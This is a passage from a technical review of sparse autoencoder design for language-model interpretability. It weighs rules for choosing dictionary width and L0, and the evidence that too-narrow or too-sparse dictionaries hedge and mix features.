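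Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the steering test on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B but chose and labelled the latents differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and looked for latents that fired on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", whereas *AxBench* had used automatic labels from Neuronpedia. They kept up to 50 good matches per site that also appeared to influence the model's output, and chose the steering strength separately for each latent rather than using a single setting for all of them, as *AxBench* had done.

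On several of the sites, the SAEs now steered about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training small additional matrices, but still worse than prompting. The comparison favors the SAEs a little, because the new labels were simpler and the scores for prompting also rose. Still, the SAEs closed most of their gap with prompting in the rating for including the concept, which easier labels alone would not explain.

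The main SAEs in this experiment had 131,000 latents and an L0 of only 10 or 11. That is about a twentieth of the L0 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for a smaller dictionary on a smaller model, so if that paper is right, these latents should be badly mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried SAEs with higher L0s and saw little difference in steering. They contrast this with Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that interpretable latents steered better and that the link was clearest at low L0. Neither finding is evidence that a low L0 ruins steering.

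A mixed latent could nevertheless do well on *AxBench*. Steered with the French poetry latent that also subtracts Harry Potter, the model would still write about French poetry in fluent English and follow the instruction, and nothing in its output would show the judge that Harry Potter had become less likely. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best-matching latents out of 131,000, so they probably never tested the worst mixtures.

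### Does mixing explain the gap to simple baselines?

Hedging and mixing should both make latents worse at detection and steering, so they may be why SAEs trail simple methods. If they are, correcting the width and L0 should close the gap, and removing the correlations between features in synthetic data should narrow it.

The first prediction has weak support. Raising L0 improves probing, but in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests the SAEs with the highest L0s still did worse than logistic regression. Those L0s may still have been too low, as nobody has published an estimate of the right L0 for Gemma-2-9B. For steering, better selection of latents closed much of the gap, while changing L0 had little effect.

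Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly tested the second prediction by varying the strength of the random correlations in SynthSAEBench from zero to two and a half times the usual value. In most designs, stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as blending should. But the effect was small, so removing these correlations would still have left the SAEs well behind the supervised classifiers. The hierarchies stayed in place throughout and could still have caused a lot of blending. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried deeper hierarchies but do not report a run without any.

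Overlap between features could by itself explain much of the gap in detection. Even if a SynthSAEBench latent's encoder points exactly along its feature, the other features add interference along that direction. The activations have an average length of 28, so this interference has a standard deviation of about 28/√768, or 1. If the interference is roughly normal and the feature is active on 0.5 per cent of inputs, with an average strength of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the best possible threshold gives an F1 of about 0.92. This is closer to the matryoshka SAE's 0.88 than to the supervised classifiers' 0.974.

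The classifiers can do better because they learn from labels to tilt their directions away from the features that interfere most often. So when features overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature differs from the feature's own direction. An SAE's encoder could in principle learn the same tilt, but no term in its loss measures detection accuracy.

Weak activations also cause errors, separately from blending. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more, MCC rose for every design but F1 fell. The decoder directions improved, but the latents became worse at detecting features because a weakly active feature is hard to distinguish from interference.

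In language models, a latent may also represent something narrower than the concept a researcher wants. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where the score is the probability that the latent ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After they translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent may cleanly represent the English phrase, though absorption could also produce such gaps. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over ordinary probing, since logistic regression can already use the whole activation.

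For detection, a useful next experiment would be to give a SynthSAEBench SAE the true feature directions, tune only its thresholds, and measure F1. Blending could not explain any remaining gap to the classifiers. For steering, a test would need to measure unwanted changes, which *AxBench* does not. RAVEL, one of the measures in SAEBench, checks whether a researcher can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing another, such as its language. The RAVEL score does depend on the decoder, since it fell from 0.697 to 0.290 when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions. Running RAVEL on SAEs that differ only in L0, from about 10 to well above 200, would show whether a low L0 harms steering in the way expected from mixing.

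## Rules for choosing width and L0

The right L0 depends on the width. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature toy model, halving the number of latents lowered the best L0 by only about 30 per cent, from 11 to 7.6, because the 25 most frequent features account for more than half of all feature activations. The narrower SAE still hedged at an L0 of 7.6.

If each feature takes one latent and an SAE learns the most frequent features first, the right L0 for an SAE with n latents is the sum of the n largest feature activation probabilities. The estimates below start from an L0 of 200 at 32,768 latents, roughly what the sweeps on Gemma-2-2b suggested. They assume two simple patterns for how a feature's activation probability falls with its frequency rank, with no probability above 1.

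| Width | Right L0 if probability falls as 1/rank | Right L0 if it falls as 1/√rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 149 | 70 |
| 16,384 | 183 | 141 |
| 32,768 | 200 | 200 |
| 131,072 | 234 | 401 |

The two patterns differ by a factor of two at the narrowest width, and the real pattern in a language model is unknown. So a designer has to search for L0 again whenever the width changes.

### Lowering L0 during training

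Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to replace this search with a single training run that adjusts L0 as it goes. The method tries to find the L0 with the lowest decoder pairwise cosine similarity (c_dec). It starts from a high L0, because an SAE that starts too low may not recover. Every 100 training steps, it does the following:

1. Average c_dec over the last 10 steps.
2. Divide the change in this average since the previous check by the change in L0 made at that check. The result, g, estimates the slope of c_dec.
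3. Adjust g slightly to favour a lower L0.
4. Pass the result to Adam, a standard optimizer, which changes L0.

For example, if L0 fell from 300 to 298 and c_dec fell by 0.0002, the slope is 0.0001, so Adam lowers L0 again. If L0 fell from 180 to 178 and c_dec rose, the slope is negative, so Adam raises L0.

The third step adjusts the slope g because c_dec is nearly flat above the right L0, so noise often determines the sign of g. The published formula for the adjusted slope is g − b|g|, with b = 0.1. But Adam subtracts the slope it receives, so with the usual sign convention this formula pushes L0 up. Pushing L0 down, as intended, requires g + b|g|. If noise then makes the slope +s and −s equally often, the adjusted values are 1.1s and −0.9s, which average 0.1s. Adam divides by the typical size of the slope, so L0 drifts down at about a tenth of its full speed, however flat the curve is.

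The method worked very well in toy models. In language models it needed a lot of tuning, because the result depended on the starting L0, b, Adam's learning rate, and the smallest and largest changes allowed in L0. Because c_dec responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, the slope measured after 100 steps partly reflects earlier changes, and L0 can overshoot into a range that does lasting damage. The method also treats every change in c_dec as an effect of L0, although some of the change would have happened anyway as the decoder trained.

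### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use the minimum description length (MDL) principle to choose an SAE's width and L0 together. They treat the SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who has the decoder. They set a limit on reconstruction error, train SAEs of different widths and L0s that all meet it, and select the one that needs the fewest bits.

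For each active latent, the sender has to state which latent it is and what value it has. With L latents and B bits per value, the total is at most

L0 × (B + log₂ L)

A public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes about 1,405 bits to describe each token's activation. Each active latent needs 7 bits for its value and about 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

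The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one latent is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiply the 7 bits by the 1,999 needed to identify the latent, whereas their formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE's 1,405.

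A dictionary that memorised a dataset of a billion tokens would be harder to reject, because identifying one of a billion latents takes only 30 bits. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which is reasonable for an ordinary SAE but not for one whose dictionary grows with the dataset. Measuring the error on new data, as Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small datasets, gives some protection against memorisation.

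A more exact count uses the entropy of each latent. If a latent is either on or off and is on with probability p, sending its state takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For the hierarchical pair from the toy models, with a parent active on 25 per cent of inputs and a child on 5 per cent, the costs are:

| Dictionary and code | Calculation | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
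| Clean latents, each sent separately | H(0.25) + H(0.05) | 1.098 |
| Full absorption, each sent separately | H(0.20) + H(0.05) | 1.008 |
| Clean latents, with the child sent only when the parent is active | H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2) | 0.992 |

The shortest description has full absorption under the ordinary code, but not under a code that uses the feature hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose SAE designs with this hierarchical structure.

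They also argue that MDL can prevent some unnecessary feature splitting. Suppose two features are each active on 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE could use one latent for each, or three latents: one for each feature alone and one for the combination. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. But if the features are independent, it takes 0.954 bits and the two-latent version takes 0.938, so MDL selects two latents. At this frequency, the three-latent version has the shorter description once the correlation exceeds about 0.16, so MDL can still select composite latents for modestly correlated features.

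Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits. Among BatchTopK SAEs with about the same error, the one with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments, and wider SAEs with a lower L0 had latents that resembled whole digits. Strokes are a sensible answer, but nobody knows the true features of these images, and the test did not include a language model.

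Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL cannot be used to choose L0 for a given width, because it requires comparing SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, changing L0 changes the error, so usually only one L0 is left to consider. The designer still has to choose the permitted error, and that choice largely determines L0.

Mixing can also make MDL select the wrong SAE. In the 50-feature toy model, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. A clean dictionary would need roughly eight active latents to match that error. At 7 bits per value, the mixed SAE takes 63 bits and the clean one about 101, so MDL selects the mixed SAE. Requiring near-zero error would avoid this mistake in the toy model, but SAEs for language models never reach zero error at the L0s that designers use.

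### Matching the length of the activation

Another approach is to choose the number of active latents separately for each input. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, do this using Pythagoras' theorem. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared latent values. Their "top-AFA" rule (for approximate feature activation) ranks the latents by value and adds them in order until the length calculated from their values is as close as possible to the activation's length. For an activation of length 5 and latent values of 4, 3 and 1, the running sums of squares are 16, 25 and 26, so the rule keeps the first two latents, whose squares sum to the activation's squared length of 25.

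The rule depends on the directions being nearly at right angles. A theorem in the paper limits the mismatch between the two squared lengths to a factor that depends on ε(L − 1), where ε is the largest cosine between any two decoder directions. This limit is not useful in practice for the SAEs in the experiments. With 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, at least one pair of directions must have a cosine of 0.035 or more. ε(L − 1) is therefore at least about 430, but the theorem gives an upper limit only when ε(L − 1) is below 1. If the overlaps are random, the squared lengths should typically agree to within about 5 per cent, but related features may have larger, mostly positive overlaps.

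Matching lengths also does not distinguish clean latents from blended ones. The sum of two features at strength 1 has length √2. Two clean latents, each with a value of 1, match this length, and so does a single blended latent with a value of √2.

Lee, Davies and colleagues claim that the rule removes the need to choose k. Training requires an extra loss term for the difference in length, though, and the weight of that term has a large effect on L0. These are the results for layer 6 of GPT-2:

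| SAE | Setting | L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-AFA | Weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.000185 |
| top-AFA | Weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |
| top-AFA | Weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| top-AFA | Weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| BatchTopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | k = 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.000165 |

The best top-AFA setting has slightly less reconstruction error than the best BatchTopK SAE but activates about twice as many latents. Both L0s exceed 768, the number of dimensions in the activations, and 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any activation. The low error is therefore weak evidence that the latents match features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that the extra weight may control L0 and that the resulting L0s are much higher than most designers consider practical.

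### Using noise to switch latents off

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the number of active latents vary, but starts from a variational autoencoder. The encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random draw z from that distribution. Training turns an unneeded latent into pure noise, with a mean of 0 and σ close to 1. The decoder can block this noise only by giving the latent a weight of zero, which switches it off for every input.

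VAEase sends the decoder (1 − σ)z instead of z. When σ is close to 1, the result is close to zero, so the latent is off for that input only, and when σ is close to 0, z passes through almost unchanged. Training also sets the allowed reconstruction error, so the designer doesn't set L0 or a sparsity coefficient.

Lu and colleagues prove that the best VAEase solution recovers the structure of data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces. They also report that VAEase produces sparser codes than SAEs of the same capacity without a loss in reconstruction, including on language model activations. A two-dimensional surface needs two active latents, and many different pairs can describe it, so recovering the surface does not guarantee recovering the features. When L0 is too low, mixing also produces sparser codes at the same error, so this comparison cannot show that VAEase has cleaner latents.

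Variational autoencoders use approximate Bayesian inference, which could in principle help with choosing width too. Bayesian dictionary learning, which predates today's SAEs, infers the number of directions from the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a Bayesian prior as one way to build description length into an SAE's loss, but leave this for future work.

### Setting a firing rate for each latent

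*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues) introduces Group Bias Adaptation, which controls how often individual latents fire. The method divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target firing rate. Every 50 training steps, it measures how often each latent fires and adjusts the encoder biases. A latent that fires too often gets a lower bias, which makes firing harder. The adjustments also prevent latents from dying.

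A single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others, and using several target frequencies addresses this. According to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, a feature is mainly picked up by latents with a target close to its frequency. If a feature is more frequent than the highest target, a limit on the bias allows its latent to exceed the target.

Chen and colleagues describe the method as free of tuning, but the designer's choice of target firing rates still partly determines L0. For example, suppose a designer divides 32,768 latents into eight equal groups, sets the first group's target at 2 per cent and halves the target for each following group. If every latent fires at its target rate, L0 is about 163. If the first target is 4 per cent instead, L0 is about 326. The actual L0 can differ because latents may miss their targets.

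The method comes with a proof that it recovers all the features, under these conditions:

- The activations are sparse random combinations of a fixed set of feature directions, as in Chen and colleagues' statistical model.
- The training algorithm is a simplified version of the one they use in practice.
- The biases, and with them the target firing rates, stay within a certain range.
- The features are sufficiently balanced.
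- The SAE is wide enough for some latents to start out well aligned with the features.

The width condition excludes the case that causes hedging, so the guarantee doesn't help a designer whose dictionary is too narrow.

Chen and colleagues report that, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the method matches the best balance of sparsity and reconstruction and learns more consistent latents across training runs than TopK. Consistency is useful because a latent that appears in only one run is hard to trust, but consistent latents can still blend features. In the one-latent toy model, the loss has a single minimum at a blend of parent and child, so every run should learn the same blended latent. A better test would be to run the method on SynthSAEBench and compare its latents with the known features.

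### Comparing dictionaries

Designers can also compare trained SAEs to see which latents they share. The usual method finds, for each latent in one dictionary, the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other. This assumes that real features should keep appearing, unlike accidents of training. Work on choosing SAE settings by feature recovery goes back to Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022). Lee, Davies and colleagues report that Sharkey et al. found SAEs could recover known features in toy data when the L1 coefficient was in a "Goldilocks zone".

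Agreement between runs would be a poor rule for choosing width or L0, because maximising it would favour a narrow SAE and a low L0, the two settings that cause the most blending. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160m from different random seeds. The share of matching latents fell as width or k increased. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one SAE.

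Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared widths instead. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They called a latent in a larger SAE "novel" if its highest cosine with the smaller SAE's latents was at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. They then added latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, one at a time:

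| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE at once lowered the error by almost 10 per cent. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. So the smaller SAE was missing information that the larger one had, as the explanation of hedging assumes.

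Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and absorption makes it less reliable. Under full absorption, a child's latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its parent's latent, so the comparison would count the child's latent as a reconstruction latent even if the smaller SAE had no latent for the child. This may explain some of the 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error.

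A designer might use this test to stop widening an SAE once a larger one adds few novel latents. The GPT-2 results show no such point. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 lowered the squared error by 18 per cent, and doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 still lowered it by 5 per cent. The average L0 stayed between 35 and 44 throughout, although the right L0 should rise with width. The widest SAEs may have been too sparse, so mixing could have produced some of their novel latents.

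Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by combining novel latents from several SAEs. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison is less impressive because the combined dictionaries have much higher L0s. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width.

Unless the decoder was retrained, performance declined once the dictionary included latents from too many widths, because overlapping latents added the same direction more than once. Hedging would contribute to this, because if a parent's latent already contains 0.2 of a child feature, adding a clean latent for the child makes the reconstruction contain 1.2 of it. Building a larger SAE this way therefore requires retraining the decoder, which Bussmann and Leask did on 100 million tokens.

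### Does a correct size exist?

All these rules assume that a correct width and L0 exist, but features may keep splitting into finer ones as dictionaries get wider. In Bussmann and Leask's SAEs, a single latent for weekdays at width 768 became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and the other days at width 49,152. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger dictionaries are not simply more complete versions of smaller ones. A small SAE might have six latents for three colours and three shapes, while a large one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger SAE lowers L0 from 2 to 1 but no longer represents colours and shapes separately. The paper therefore treats the choice of width as subjective and recommends trying several widths for each task.

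Features with a more complicated shape than a single direction strengthen the objection. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows that, if each latent serves only one feature and different features lie at right angles, the expected loss is a sum

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it is active. For an ordinary feature, one latent is enough, so the right width is the number of features. For a curved feature, each extra latent may reduce the loss a little further, and there is no natural place to stop.

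Suppose a curved feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs and has a loss of 1/n with n latents. A rare ordinary feature is active on 0.01 per cent of inputs and has a loss of 1 without a latent and 0 with one. Training to minimise the total loss would give the curved feature 32 latents before giving the rare one any. So even a very wide dictionary could lack latents for some ordinary features, and those features could still cause hedging if they were correlated with others.

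L0 can be right or wrong for a given width even if no width is correct. The toy SAE with 25 latents was too narrow, but it still had a best L0. A coarse dictionary can also be useful without being complete. A small SAE can reasonably represent "weekday", but not "French poetry minus Harry Potter", which isn't a reasonable concept at any level of detail.

However, the weekday latent also shows how hard it can be to tell a general feature from a blend. In a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask note that its direction is close to the average of the directions for the individual days. A general weekday feature would explain this, but hedging would also produce it, since a lone latent would contain each day in proportion to how often it appears. A researcher could distinguish the two by training the small SAE on text in which Monday is five times as frequent as each of the other days. A blended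 latent should move towards Monday, while a clean latent for the general feature should stay where it is.

There is less reason to think a right value exists for width than for L0, because widening the SAE can reduce hedging but probably can't remove it. Even for L0, the right value may be a range, because different latents need different thresholds. It also depends on the training texts, which determine how often each feature is active.

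### What a designer can do now

None of these rules can automatically determine both width and L0 for a language model. The most practical approach is to choose the width based on the task and available compute, then compare several L0s at that width. The compute requirements below are for an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on 500 million tokens, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sweep on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b.

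| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train one SAE at each of four L0s, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 | 2 billion tokens |
| Compute c_dec for each SAE | One matrix multiplication per SAE and about 4.3 gigabytes of memory for the result |
| Run sparse probing on each SAE | Labelled texts and a small classifier for each task, but no further SAE training |
| Train two more seeds at the best three L0s | 3 billion tokens |
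| Widen the chosen SAE by 64 latents to look for hedging | 500 million tokens |

This comes to 5.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it would take to train three seeds at each of eight L0s. Comparing three widths would roughly triple the total. For wide SAEs, the designer should calculate c_dec in blocks, because the table of cosines grows with the square of the width and would take about 69 gigabytes at 131,072 latents.

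If c_dec rises sharply once L0 falls below some value, the designer should reject L0s below that value. Sparse probing can then help choose among the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec and sparse probing together where labelled data exist. They consider c_dec most useful for models of biology or chemistry, which may lack labelled tests and where c_dec may be the only practical way to detect an L0 that is too low.

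If only one training run is possible, starting with a high L0 and lowering it gradually is safer than starting low. A JumpReLU SAE is a reasonable choice, since it lost less probing performance at high L0 than BatchTopK did. For general concepts, the designer could add a balanced matryoshka loss, which increases training time by about 50 per cent with five levels. The balance may need tuning at the new L0.

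Researchers who use public SAEs can avoid the lowest L0s without training their own, because many releases offer several L0s for the same layer and width. They should still check the latents they plan to use. For detection, they should read texts that activate a latent weakly as well as strongly, and look for texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. For steering, they should also measure whether the intervention changes related concepts that should stay the same. Each check requires some labelled examples and runs of the language model, but no new SAE.
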